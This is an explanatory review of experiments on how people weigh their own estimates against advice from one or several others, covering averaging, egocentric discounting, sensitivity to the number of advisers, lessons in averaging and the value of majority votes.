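Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, examined whether people take advantage of averaging their own estimates. They asked 285 students in Basel 20 questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of the world's adults who can read. When the students answered again later, one group did so as if for the first time. A second group had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make an alternative guess. A third group questioned their estimates in a similar way on both occasions. All participants then saw their two guesses and gave a final answer, with a small payment for accuracy.

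| | Answered again | Questioned the first guess | Questioned both guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between the two guesses | 6.7 points | 11.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Pairs of guesses that bracketed the truth | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| People who mostly combined their guesses | 41% | 62% | 63% |
| People who mostly weighted them about equally | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Average error of the first guess | 18.7 points | 18.5 points | 17.0 points |
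| Average error if they had averaged | 18.6 points | 18.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Average error of the final answer | 18.9 points | 18.3 points | 17.2 points |

Herzog and Hertwig counted people as combining their two guesses if their final answer lay between them on most questions. Many did this, but few gave the guesses roughly equal weight. Others usually picked one guess, switched between strategies or gave a new answer outside the range. In a similar earlier experiment by Johannes Müller-Trede, about half of the participants tended to combine their guesses and about a quarter tended to go outside the range.

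Reluctance to average therefore does not depend on distrust of other people. In all three groups, the Basel students' final answers were less accurate than a plain average would have been, but by less than one percentage point. The difference was small because each student's two guesses were so alike. Averaging with another person's estimate would have helped them more.

People were more likely to combine their guesses when the guesses were further apart. Herzog and Hertwig interpret this as hedging, because a compromise protects against choosing the worse of two very different guesses. Telling people to contradict themselves also made them combine more, even after allowing for the larger gaps between their guesses. Both results make sense if people average to avoid a bad mistake or to respect two good arguments, even if they don't expect the errors to partly cancel.

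A later study, *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, compared three ways of prompting a second guess. Participants' final answers were reliably more accurate than their first only when they took another person's perspective. But they became more confident in all three conditions, so greater confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has used their two guesses well.

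### Why people might expect larger groups to do better

Many people seem to expect larger groups to give better answers. Richardson and Keil's participants wanted a larger crowd for questions about preferences, and in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds* participants rated larger groups as more accurate. Far fewer people seem to understand that individual errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll's participants often missed this with only two judges, where it is easiest to see.

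Someone can hold the first belief without the second, because there are other reasons to prefer a large group. For example, a large group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If one person in ten knows it, a group of three includes such a person 27% of the time, a group of ten 65% and a group of fifty more than 99%.

That reasoning is correct, and it might lead someone to rate a group of fifty far above a group of three. But it gives her little reason to follow the group's average. If she values a group because she thinks one member knows the stranger's age, she will want to find that person, whose guess counts for only 2% of an average of fifty.

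## Advice experiments that vary the number of advisers

People give advice too little weight relative to the benchmark, even when they have only one adviser. Across the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the average weight on advice was 0.39. Even for advisers who seemed good, it was 0.48, just below the benchmark of 0.5 for one equally accurate adviser.

The real weights may be somewhat lower. Studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the published record. A statistical correction for this lowers the average to 0.41 for advisers who seemed good, and lowers the other averages by up to 0.03. Researchers also usually score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the averages.

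The meta-analysis provides little evidence about group size. Bailey's team found no difference between one piece of advice and several, but fewer than 6% of the studies examined this. They also classed the average of several earlier participants' estimates as good advice, alongside advice from experts. Some of the judges behind the 0.48 figure had therefore received a group's average estimate, and their benchmark was well above 0.5.

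### Discounting an adviser of equal skill

People who give an adviser less than half the weight may think they are more accurate than the adviser. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, examined this possibility with 89 people in two experiments. On each trial, participants saw a cloud of dots for half a second, some of them moving in the same direction. They marked that direction and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, whose accuracy the researchers set relative to the participant's own.

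The researchers also calculated how far an ideal reasoner with the same information would have moved on each trial. Since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, the reference weight for advice was 0.5. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and each adviser were, but this did not reliably bring their weights closer to the ideal ones.

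Participants discounted the advice even though they thought the advisers were about as accurate as themselves. In the first experiment, they estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the advisers' at 56%; the actual figures were 46% and 45%. Even when an adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than they were, they gave its advice less than half the weight. Their final answers were 6 points less accurate than this adviser's, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

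Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but their weights rose only about a third as fast as the ideal ones. Insensitivity to the number of advisers would look similar, because people would respond in the right direction but not by enough. Zonca and colleagues showed participants only one adviser at a time, so their results don't show how people respond to the number of advisers.

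### One, two or three advisers

In *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences*, Lim and Lee (2020) asked 77 students at Seoul National University to guess the popularity of 120 works of art. The works came in five sets of 24, such as paintings and fashion designs, and the students bet virtual coins on the places they thought each work was likely to take in its set's popularity ranking. Lim and Lee took the true ranking from a survey of 100 other people. The students sat around a table in groups of three or four, unable to see one another's screens. In a second round, the computer showed them the bets that zero, one, two or three of the others had placed on the same work, and they bet again.

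Because the advisers were real, Lim and Lee could calculate which weights would have brought the students closest to the truth. One other student's guess was off by 5.0 places on average, the average of two guesses by 4.6 and the average of three by 4.3. If the errors had been independent, averaging three guesses would have cut the error by about 42%, but here it cut the error by about 15%, evidently because the students made many of the same mistakes.

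The best weights were still close to n/(n + 1), as they should be when the judge shares her advisers' errors. Lim and Lee fitted a rule with an overall weight and an adjustment for the number of advisers. The best overall weight was 0.63, and the students' was 0.49. From one adviser to three, the best weight rose by 0.26 and the students' weight by 0.17. The figures in the table are the overall weight minus half the rise for one adviser, and plus half the rise for three.

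| Other students' guesses | n/(n + 1) | Best weight | Students' weight | Best odds | Students' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 1.35 |

The students discounted a single adviser, giving a weight of 0.41 where 0.50 was best. With three advisers, the ratio of the weight on advice to the weight on their own estimates should have tripled, but it roughly doubled. If they had discounted every adviser equally and taken full account of the number, they would have given three advisers a combined weight of about 0.67 instead of 0.57.

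The size of this effect is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Lim and Lee report a rise of 0.168 for the students, but their 95% interval, 0.045 to 0.120, does not contain it. The interval may come from an earlier version of the analysis that coded one, two and three advisers as −1, 0 and 1 instead of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, though this is not confirmed in the paper. Halving the steps would double the interval to 0.09–0.24, with 0.168 near its middle. A rise within the doubled interval would mean that the students' odds increased by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7. If the printed interval is right and the estimate is wrong, the factor would be about 1.4. In either case, the students responded to the number of advisers, but less than they should have.

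Lim and Lee conclude, more favourably, that people use the number of opinions effectively and could come close to the best weights if they overcame their bias toward their own estimates. The odds suggest otherwise. If the students had stopped discounting advice and given one adviser a weight of 0.50, but had still only doubled their odds for three, they would have given three advisers a weight of 0.66, compared with the best weight of 0.76.

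The students also responded to how closely the others agreed. They gave the others' average 0.15 more weight when agreement was above the median than when it was below, almost as large as the difference in weight between one adviser and three. The best weight would have differed by only 0.07. When other people agree, their average tends to be more accurate, but often because the item is easy, so the judge's own guess is likely to be good too. Agreement is therefore a weaker reason to give up one's own guess than it seems. An extra adviser, by contrast, improves the others' average without improving the judge's first guess.

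### Two, four or eight opinions

Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events from the previous 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw their own answer again along with two, four or eight others, which a computer had drawn at random from the answers of 90 earlier students. Each student saw the same number of other answers for every event and earned a bonus for each final answer with a smaller error than average.

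| Opinions shown | Error of first answer | Error of final answer | Error of the average of all answers | Error of the median of all answers | Average distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4 years | 51.7 years | 46.9 years | 46.1 years | 36.2 years |
| 4 | 69.6 years | 50.2 years | 42.8 years | 41.1 years | 38.3 years |
| 8 | 71.5 years | 47.8 years | 40.7 years | 36.9 years | 38.2 years |

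The advice reduced students' errors by 27%, 28% and 33% as the number of opinions increased. Most of the benefit came with the first two opinions, partly because the answers in the pool shared errors. Averaging all the answers, including the students' own, would have reduced errors by 33%, 39% and 43%, so students got about three quarters of that improvement at every group size.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, cite this experiment as evidence that judges give other people's opinions about the same total weight, however many there are. The last column of the table is weak evidence for this, even though students moved almost the same distance in all three groups, because distance is a poor measure of sensitivity to number. The average of eight opinions usually lies closer to a judge's own answer than the average of two, because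 its errors are smaller. If everyone is equally accurate, a judge who follows the benchmark moves only about 15% further for eight opinions than for two.

The students moved about 6% further. Allowing for the shorter distance to the larger group's average, this implies that the weight they gave the advice rose by roughly a fifth, compared with a third at the benchmark. The gap is wider when the weights are expressed as odds. A judge whose weight on advice rises by a fifth, say from 0.40 to 0.48, multiplies her odds by only 1.4, although there are four times as many advisers. The calculation is rough because a few wildly wrong dates can shift the averages a lot.

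The number of opinions did not affect how often students ignored them all and kept their first answer, which they did in 38%, 39% and 40% of cases. Fewer than 5% of the first answers were correct.

Yaniv and Milyavsky also tested which simple rules best reproduced the final answers. With four or eight opinions, the best rules dropped the one or two furthest from the student's own answer and averaged the rest, which they call egocentric trimming. In the photograph example, suppose the three advisers guess 38, 33 and 31, an average of 34. A judge who started at 39 should end at 35.25, the average of all four guesses. If she drops the 31 and averages the rest, she ends at 36.7, which puts a weight of 0.47 on the advisers' average. If she also drops the 33, she ends at 38.5 and that weight falls to 0.10, although she weighted the remaining adviser's guess equally with her own.

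Leaving out some opinions can be sensible, because removing the most extreme answers or taking the median usually improves on the average when a few people are wildly wrong. With eight opinions, the median missed by 36.9 years and the average by 40.7. The students' mistake was to judge how extreme an answer was by its distance from their own answer instead of from the rest of the group. Egocentric trimming is only a rough description of what they did, because the best of these rules missed their final answers by 24 to 29 years on average, when the students had moved only about 37 years.

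A second experiment tested the effect of distance directly. The computer generated two pieces of advice for each of 75 students, one close to the student's first answer and one three times as far away. In a statistical model of the final answers, the students' first answers had a weight of 0.49, the close advice 0.37 and the distant advice 0.16, compared with a third each under equal weighting.

By another measure, the students gave their own answers a weight of 0.71, but this figure is probably too high. On half the questions, the two pieces of advice lay on opposite sides of the student's answer, so their average was close to it and the measure became unreliable. When both pieces lay on the same side, the weight on the student's own answer was 0.54 if the advice pointed toward the truth and 0.63 if it pointed away. The advice therefore got a weight of 0.46 or 0.37, less than the two thirds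 it would get if all three answers counted equally.

### Judges with no opinion of their own

If judges underuse advice because they favour their own opinions, they should use it better when they have no opinion of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this by asking people to estimate the calories in various foods. Some participants were told the food's name, made an estimate and then saw five estimates from earlier participants. Others saw six earlier estimates but had only a letter in place of the name, as in "one serving of K". Both groups therefore had six estimates.

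| | Error when judges knew the food | Error when the food was hidden | Error of the average of the estimates available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: judges who knew the food gave a first estimate | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| Study 2: nobody gave a first estimate | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
| Study 3: five estimates, and the hidden food revealed later | 78.2 | 63.9 | about 57 |

People who did not know what food they were judging were more accurate in all three studies. In the first study, people who knew the food kept their own estimate 52.5% of the time. Those who did not know it settled on the first estimate in the list 12.3% of the time, and their answers were closer to the average of all six estimates.

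Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also calculated how much information the judges had wasted. In the first study, a single estimate was off by 91.2 calories on average, the average of two by 74.1 and the average of six by 55.2. Judges who knew the food were off by 76.2, so with six estimates they did about as well as someone who averages two.

In the second study, nobody gave a first estimate, but knowing the food's name was still a disadvantage, so the effect does not depend on making people commit to a number. People presumably formed an opinion as soon as they read the name, and then preferred estimates that agreed with it. In the third study, participants first answered without knowing the food, then learned its name and could change their answer. They changed it about 80% of the time, and their error rose slightly, from 63.9 to 66.2, which was still lower than the 78.2 of people who had known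 the food from the start.

Favouring one's own opinion explains only about half of the lost accuracy. In the first study, judges who knew what the food was had an error 21 calories larger than that of a plain average, and hiding its identity cut this gap by 10 calories. The rest remained when people had no opinion to defend, so they were also not very good at combining other people's estimates. A person who cannot easily average a list of numbers will gain less from having more advisers.

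The researchers think people prefer their own opinions because they know the reasons behind them. A judge knows why she thinks an orange has 100 calories, but not why an adviser thinks it has 320, so she has more evidence in mind for her own figure. The researchers favor this explanation over the ideas that people think themselves superior or want to be consistent. A wish to be consistent is less likely because participants answered privately and earned money for accuracy, and in the last two studies those who knew the food had not given a first estimate. In earlier experiments, judges who knew more about a subject gave advice less weight, and judges gave poor advice less weight than good advice. A general belief in one's own superiority would not predict these differences.

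Access to reasons could also explain why people respond weakly to the number of advisers, since three advisers who give only estimates supply no more reasons than one. But this explanation does not fit all the evidence. Zonca and colleagues' participants judged the direction of moving dots, a task with few reasons to remember, and still discounted advice about as much as people usually do.

### Judges who choose how many opinions to see

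In ordinary life, people often decide how many others to ask for advice. Hütter and Ache let participants do this in two of their three experiments. Participants estimated the calories in a dish and saw one other person's estimate, which was either close to their own or far from it. They could then ask for as many more estimates as they liked before giving a final answer. In one experiment the additional estimates were similar to one another, and in the other they varied as much as real people's estimates do.

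People asked for more opinions when the first was far from their own. They also gave the advice more weight when they had seen more estimates, and this held whichever unusual trials the researchers excluded.

This is evidence that people give advice more weight when they have seen more opinions, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment in which the researcher sets the number. Someone who is unsure how many calories a fish pasta contains may ask for more opinions and also be readier to change her mind. Her uncertainty could then explain why she gave the advice more weight, even if she paid no attention to how many opinions she had seen.

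Hütter and Ache's participants also gave distant advice more weight than close advice, the opposite of what Yaniv and Milyavsky found. Hütter and Ache suggest that advice at a middling distance has the most influence, because very close advice only confirms what the judge already thinks and very distant advice may seem implausible. But in two of their three experiments, the result reversed when they included every trial, because the weight on advice is so erratic at small distances.

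### Separate estimates or one average

A judge who hears from several people can see their estimates one by one, as Yaniv's participants did, or see only the average. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers compared the two formats in an experiment with 216 subjects, reported in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2021). The formats improved estimates by similar amounts. But people followed the others more when they saw only the average, and this difference grew with the number of estimates averaged.

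Egocentric trimming would produce this pattern. A judge who sees estimates of 38, 33 and 31 can decide that 38, the closest to her own, is the sensible one and disregard the others. If she sees only that three people gave an average of 34, she cannot pick out a close estimate. A longer list is more likely to include an estimate near hers, and with nine other guesses, a judge whose own guess is fairly typical will nearly always find one.

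The format of the advice therefore affects how sensitive people appear to be to the number of advisers. Judges who see a list of estimates may respond weakly to the number because they choose from the list. Showing them an average and stating the group's size prevents this. It also spares them from combining the estimates, which even judges without an opinion did imperfectly. But an average hides how far the advisers disagreed, which a judge needs to know to discount an extreme answer.

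### Two judges and one adviser

Another way to test whether people take account of number is to vary how many people make the first estimate. Suppose two people independently estimate a stranger's age, average their answers and then hear from one adviser who is as accurate as each of them. The adviser's estimate is one of three, so it deserves a weight of one third, rather than the half it would deserve if one person had made the first estimate. In general, n advisers deserve a weight of n/(n + m) when m people have made the first estimate. The ratio of the weight on advice to the weight on the first estimate is then n/m, so going from one judge to two should halve it.

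Real judges would start from a lower weight. A person who moves 37% of the way toward an adviser gives the advice 0.59 times as much weight as her own estimate. If a pair discounted advice as much as she does but fully accounted for being two people, that ratio would halve to 0.29, and they would move 23% of the way.

Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested this reasoning in their 2019 paper *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*. In three studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, the pairs consistently heeded advice less. The researchers predicted this behaviour well by assuming that pairs discounted advice as much as individuals did and understood that an outside opinion adds less to two opinions than to one.

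That suggests people do take account of number when the extra person is on their own side. But the pairs also took less advice when their first estimate was not accurate enough to justify it. Pairs who confer, like those in Minson and Mueller's experiment, may be hardly more accurate than one person, and an adviser then deserves almost half the weight. The pairs did not seem to allow for this. Talking to a partner could also have led them to take less advice by making them more confident, and earlier research had found that pairs were more confident than individuals. The low weight that pairs gave to advice is therefore not conclusive evidence that they were counting opinions.

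### What a response to a stated number reveals

When researchers randomly assign how many opinions a judge sees, any difference in the weight the judge gives them must be due to the number or to something that comes with it. Lim and Lee's experiment is the clearest of these experiments because the number changed from one item to the next, which made it easy to notice. Each of Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants saw the same number of opinions every time, either two, four or eight, and so had no other number to compare it with. This may be one reason their response to the number looks weaker, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

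Such experiments are much less informative about why the response falls short, because different behaviour can produce the same average weights. Suppose a judge ignores advice on one question in five, whatever the number of advisers, and gives it exactly the benchmark weight on the other four. Her average weight will be 0.40 for one adviser and 0.60 for three, close to the 0.41 and 0.57 of the students in Seoul. Her odds will rise by a factor of only 2.25, although she takes full account of the number of advisers whenever she uses advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that people kept their own answers about 39% of the time at every group size, so this is a realistic possibility.

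A judge who suspects that her advisers think alike would also respond weakly to their number. A correlation of only 0.25 between the advisers' errors, with no correlation between their errors and hers, would justify doubling her odds for three advisers instead of tripling them. Someone who drops the most distant opinions may also end up with weights like these, without holding any particular belief about sample size.

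Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A judge who ignores advice on some questions needs a reason to consider it every time. One who suspects that the advisers think alike needs to know where their estimates came from. One who drops distant opinions would do better with the average of the opinions than with a list of them. To find out which explanation fits a judge, a researcher has to look at individual answers as well as averages, and ask what the judge believes about the group.

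## Whether people who understand averaging follow groups more

In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds* (2009), Albert Mannes measured both what people believe about groups and how they use group advice. Participants thought larger groups were more accurate, and they relied more on advice from groups than from individuals, but the size of the group made only a modest difference. Most gave too much weight to their initial beliefs and too little to the group's judgment. Mannes concluded that people acknowledge the wisdom of crowds in principle, but that it is "only shallowly manifest in observed behavior".

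Mannes's result concerns participants in general, so it leaves open whether the people who understand averaging best also respond most to the size of a group. If they do, teaching people about averages should improve their use of advice. Diego Fernandez-Duque of Villanova University tested for this link in two experiments, which he presented on a conference poster in 2019.

### A test of averaging and a test of advice

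In the poster *Lay statistics and advice taking*, Fernandez-Duque first wrote a ten-item test to measure understanding. It had three questions on the law of large numbers, five on the wisdom of crowds and two on how to use an average. The poster gives one example of each type.

| Question | Answer scored as correct | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Which is likely to be closest to tomorrow's temperature in Omaha: one person's forecast, the average of two or the average of three? | The average of three | 86% |
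| Does the better squash player have a better chance in a game to 9 points, in a game to 15, or the same chance in both? | A game to 15 | 32% |
| You guess that a tree is 150 feet tall, and three friends' guesses average 190. Is the truth likely to be closest to 150, 170, 180 or 190? | 180 | 41% |

The mean score among 334 people was 5.7 out of 10, and paying for correct answers did not raise it. The temperature question was the easiest of the ten. It only required people to choose the best of the three group sizes, shown side by side, much like the test problems about single samples that people usually solve.

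The squash question depends on the same principle, because each point is evidence of who plays better. If the better player wins 55% of the points, she wins a game to 9 about 66% of the time and a game to 15 about 71% of the time, ignoring the rules on serving and ties. Only a third of people chose the longer game, which is what guessing would produce. Many people who expect three forecasts to be more accurate than one apparently don't see that the same reasoning applies to a longer game.

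The tree question most resembles taking advice. Answering 180 gives the friends' average a weight of 0.75, the benchmark for three advisers. But the wording is flawed, because 180 isn't necessarily the option most likely to be closest to the true height, although it has the smallest typical error. If people's guesses about the tree scatter with a standard deviation of 40 feet, the true height is closest to 180 about 20% of the time and to 190 about 40% of the time, since 190 is the nearest option for every height above 185. Some people who chose 190 may therefore have reasoned well, so the 41% figure may understate how many understood the problem.

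In the first advice experiment, 172 online workers guessed the ages of people in ten photographs. They then saw each face again, along with their guess and a piece of advice, and could revise the guess. Some participants read that the advice was another participant's estimate, and others read that it was the average of three participants' estimates. The advice was identical, so any difference in how people used it came from the label. A second experiment repeated the comparison with factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States.

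| Task | Source of the advice | Benchmark weight | Observed weight | Observed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | One person | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Ages | Three people | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| World facts | One person | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| World facts | Three people | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In both tasks, people gave more weight to three advisers than to one, but the odds rose by a factor of only 1.4 when they should have tripled.

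Chance is unlikely to explain why the response was so small. The published test statistic for the age task implies a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.14 for the rise in weight. If people had discounted each adviser equally and taken full account of the number of advisers, the weight would have risen from 0.35 to 0.62. That rise of 0.27 is almost twice the upper end of the interval.

Fernandez-Duque then found that people with higher test scores did not distinguish more between one adviser and three. In the age task, high scorers tended to distinguish slightly less (p = 0.07), and in the second task the scores made no difference.

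That is a little too strong. The mean and spread of the test scores imply a reliability of between about 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 would mean that the questions ranked people with perfect consistency. A noisy measure of understanding makes a positive link with behaviour look smaller but does not tend to reverse it. Since the observed trend was negative, a strong positive link is unlikely.

People who score well on such a test may also be better educated, more attentive or more confident in their own guesses. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. If high scorers trusted themselves more, this could have hidden some of the benefit of understanding averages. Fernandez-Duque compared people whose understanding already differed. Teaching averaging to a randomly chosen half of the participants would avoid this problem.

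A poster also leaves out details that matter. Another 70 people failed attention checks, so the first experiment lost 29% of those who took part. If more people were lost under one label than the other, the two groups would no longer be strictly comparable. Fernandez-Duque calculated weights from absolute distances, so a participant who moved from 39 to 40 after advice of 34 counted as moving toward it. That probably raised all the weights a little but would hardly change the ratio between the odds.

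### What the shortfall costs

Giving advice too little weight is costly only if it makes the final estimate less accurate. For n equally good, independent and unbiased advisers, the variance of the final estimate at any weight w is

σ²/(n + 1) + σ²(1 + 1/n)(w − w*)²

where w* is the benchmark weight, n/(n + 1). The first term is the best a judge can do, and the second is the penalty for missing the benchmark. The penalty grows with the square of the miss, so small misses cost very little.

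With three advisers and a weight of 0.43, the miss is 0.32. The variance is 0.25σ² + 0.14σ² = 0.39σ², and its square root, the judge's typical error, is 0.62σ. Taking advice has therefore reduced her typical error by 38%, about three quarters of the 50% reduction possible at the benchmark. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups.

| Task | Source of the advice | Typical error, as a share of the judge's own | Lowest possible | Share of the possible gain kept |
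|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | One person | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Ages | Three people | 62% | 50% | 76% |
| World facts | One person | 72% | 71% | 97% |
| World facts | Three people | 58% | 50% | 85% |

If a single guess about age is typically off by 8 years, a judge with three advisers ends up off by about 5 years instead of the 4 she could achieve. With one adviser, she would have been off by 5.9 years. About half of the improvement from 5.9 to 5.0 comes from the greater accuracy of the three advisers' average, and she would get it even if she gave their advice no more weight. The other half comes from the extra weight she gives it.

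Two errors contribute to the lost year of accuracy, and correcting either would recover most of it. If she still discounted each adviser but counted them as three, she would give them a weight of 0.62 and miss by about 4.2 years. If she stopped discounting each adviser but still treated the three as 1.4, she would give them a weight of 0.58 and miss by about 4.3 years.

The loss is smaller when people share some errors. If all the errors, including the judge's, correlate at 0.5, she will miss by 6.7 years at a weight of 0.43 and by 6.3 years at the benchmark, a difference of about four months. This may be closer to ordinary life than full independence, since the students in Seoul who guessed the popularity of artworks evidently shared many errors. People who respond weakly to the size of a small group therefore usually have little reason to notice any loss.

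### Why belief and use come apart

Part of the gap may arise because people overlook the number of advisers. In Fernandez-Duque's experiments, each participant saw the same label throughout and had nothing to compare it with, whereas the temperature question showed one, two and three forecasts together. Even the stated beliefs of Mannes's participants depended on how prominent the number was. The students in Seoul saw the number change from item to item and responded more strongly, but still not enough, so drawing attention to the number seems to close only part of the gap.

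People's general tendency to discount others' opinions explains a different part of the behaviour. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes the overweighting of one's own opinion as a very robust finding. This tendency explains why people give one adviser a weight of 0.35 when 0.50 would be best. But it makes people less sensitive to the number of advisers only if they keep a fixed share of the weight for themselves, however many advisers there are. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe people as doing roughly this.

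She might also treat "the average estimate of three participants" as a single opinion, because she sees one number on the screen whether it came from one person or three. The observed weights could arise even if some judges did not make this mistake. If three in ten judges took full account of the number of participants and the rest ignored it, the mean weight on advice about ages would rise from 0.35 to 0.43, as it did.

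This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Yaniv and Milyavsky's study saw each opinion separately and still responded weakly to the number of opinions. In an experiment by Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, an average influenced people more than a list did.

Doubts about independence would have to be strong to explain the results. To justify raising her odds by a factor of only 1.4, a judge would have to believe that the three advisers' errors correlate at about 0.57 with one another and not at all with hers. That might be reasonable for three friends who had talked. It is hard to justify for three strangers who had looked at the same photograph as she had, because whatever misled them about the face would probably mislead her too. In that case the benchmark stays at 0.75.

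Another explanation is that people know something true about groups but do not use it when they revise an estimate, as Kahneman and Tversky expected of sample size in general. This fits the finding that test scores were not linked to the use of advice.

Most of the test, however, doesn't measure what people need to know to use advice well. Someone can answer the temperature question by knowing that three forecasts are better than one. To use advice well, she must also know how much better, and that her own guess counts as one of four. Only two of the ten questions concern this, and fewer than half of the participants answered the tree question as intended. A person could get eight questions right and still not know whether to move a third or three quarters of the way toward the advice. This mismatch is the simplest explanation of the results, because it doesn't assume that people especially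 distrust groups or forget anything. A researcher could test it by scoring questions like the one about the tree separately and checking whether those scores predict how much weight people give to advice.

### Preferring to see for oneself

Confidence in one's own judgment can also outweigh good evidence that a group does better. In *They don't Know Better than I do*, Yonah and Kessler (2021) showed online workers a cloud of 150 dots, 5% of which moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. Participants judged the direction ten times and saw each time how 20 other people had supposedly answered. In one more trial, with a $2 bonus for a correct answer, they had to choose between watching the dots themselves and seeing the 20 answers.

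A single person was right about 67% of the time in this task, and the majority of 20 independent people would be right about 91% of the time. Even so, 70 of the 106 participants (66%) chose to watch the dots themselves rather than see the group's answers. When the researchers attributed the answers to 200 people, that share fell to 52.5%.

Across all five experiments, participants who chose to watch had been more confident in the practice trials than those who chose the group (71% against 57% on average), but no more accurate. Their preference therefore reflected their confidence rather than their accuracy.

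Some participants had to advise someone else instead of choosing for themselves, and 71% recommended watching the dots, so the preference does not come only from wanting to own a decision. Other participants learned the correct answer after every practice trial and could see that the majority had been right all ten times. Of these, 68% still chose to watch, about the same as without feedback.

Yonah and Kessler considered whether people found the dots more interesting or suspected a trick on the final trial. They think both unlikely, partly because the bonus would double participants' pay, but they could not rule either out. The all-or-nothing choice also differs from ordinary advice, where people can combine their own view with the group's. The results are most useful for explaining why some people ignore advice altogether. These people may accept that groups are usually right but still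 feel that they can see this particular answer for themselves.

### Teaching people to use advice

People who lack a rule for combining estimates might learn one from a short lesson. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which judges chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of cases and averaged the two in only about a fifth. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) tried to teach people to average more often.

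Online participants estimated the weights of 20 household objects, such as a teapot and a bar stool, from a picture and the object's dimensions. For each object, they saw an estimate they believed came from another participant, revised their own and then learned the true weight. After the first ten objects, some participants read a paragraph explaining why averaging two estimates usually helps. Others watched a video, about five minutes long, in which someone who appeared to be another participant added the two estimates on a calculator and divided by two. A third group had both lessons, and a fourth had neither.

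Yoon and colleagues ran the experiment once with realistic advice and once with advice that a computer chose so that averaging would always give almost exactly the right weight. The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison on the last ten objects | Realistic advice (896 people) | Tailored advice (494 people) |
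|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice: video against no lesson | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Weight on advice: both lessons against the text alone | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Share of estimates that improved: video against no lesson | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Overall gain in accuracy: video against no lesson | Not reliable | 0.49 |

Both lessons increased the use of advice, and the written paragraph had the larger effect when the advice was realistic. This is encouraging because a paragraph is easy to provide. It also supports the idea that many judges underuse advice because they do not know how to use it. The group without a lesson had as much practice and learned the true weight as often, so experience alone did not teach them the rule as well.

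With realistic advice, neither lesson reliably increased how much people's estimates improved overall, although more of the estimates improved. The judge's estimate and the advice fell on opposite sides of the true weight only 25% of the time, and someone who averaged every time would have improved about two thirds of her estimates. The large gains in the other version came from advice that a computer constructed using the true weight, which no real adviser could do.

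Participants thought that each piece of realistic advice came from one person, but it was the median of the first estimates from everyone in the other version. The median from nearly 500 people usually deserves far more than half the weight, even when those people share errors. By teaching participants to average their own estimate with the adviser's, the lessons may have limited the gains in accuracy that the researchers were looking for.

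The same limitation would apply to anyone who used the rule with a group, because the rule gives the average of a hundred people the same weight as one person's advice. If all the errors are independent, a judge who always goes halfway to the advice gets all of the possible gain from one equally good adviser, 85% of it from the average of three, and 55% from the average of a hundred. The 85% for three advisers is still better than the 76% that Fernandez-Duque's participants got in the age task.

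In another experiment by Yoon and colleagues, some of the 277 participants played or watched a computer game that taught, among other things, that small samples give less reliable estimates than large ones. On a set of problems that included questions about sample size, both groups improved much more than people without training. The researchers did not follow this with an advice task, and they never varied the number of advisers in their advice experiments. A lesson that combined sample size and advice would have to teach people to give equal weight to their own estimate and each adviser's, a slightly different rule from splitting the difference.

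## Votes, majorities and probability forecasts

A judge who hears that three out of four people recommend a restaurant can only change her opinion, keep it, or become more or less sure of it. How far she should trust the majority depends on both the size of the group and the share of it that agrees.

### What a majority is worth

Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and each voter independently judges it correctly 60% of the time, as in the Condorcet jury theorem. A vote for "true" then multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, just as each head did for the 60% coin, and a vote for "false" divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. After a vote of 3 to 1 for "true", the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. After a vote of 75 to 25, they are 1.5⁵⁰ to 1, or more than 600 million to 1.

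List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, uses a formula of Condorcet's to show that if voters are independent and equally competent, the reliability of a majority depends only on their competence and the margin in votes. Results of 15 to 5 and 110 to 100 are therefore equally good evidence, although the majority is 75% in the first and 52% in the second.

A judge who already has an opinion counts as one more voter. If she is as competent as the others, a margin of one against her produces a tie, and with a margin of two she does better to change her mind.

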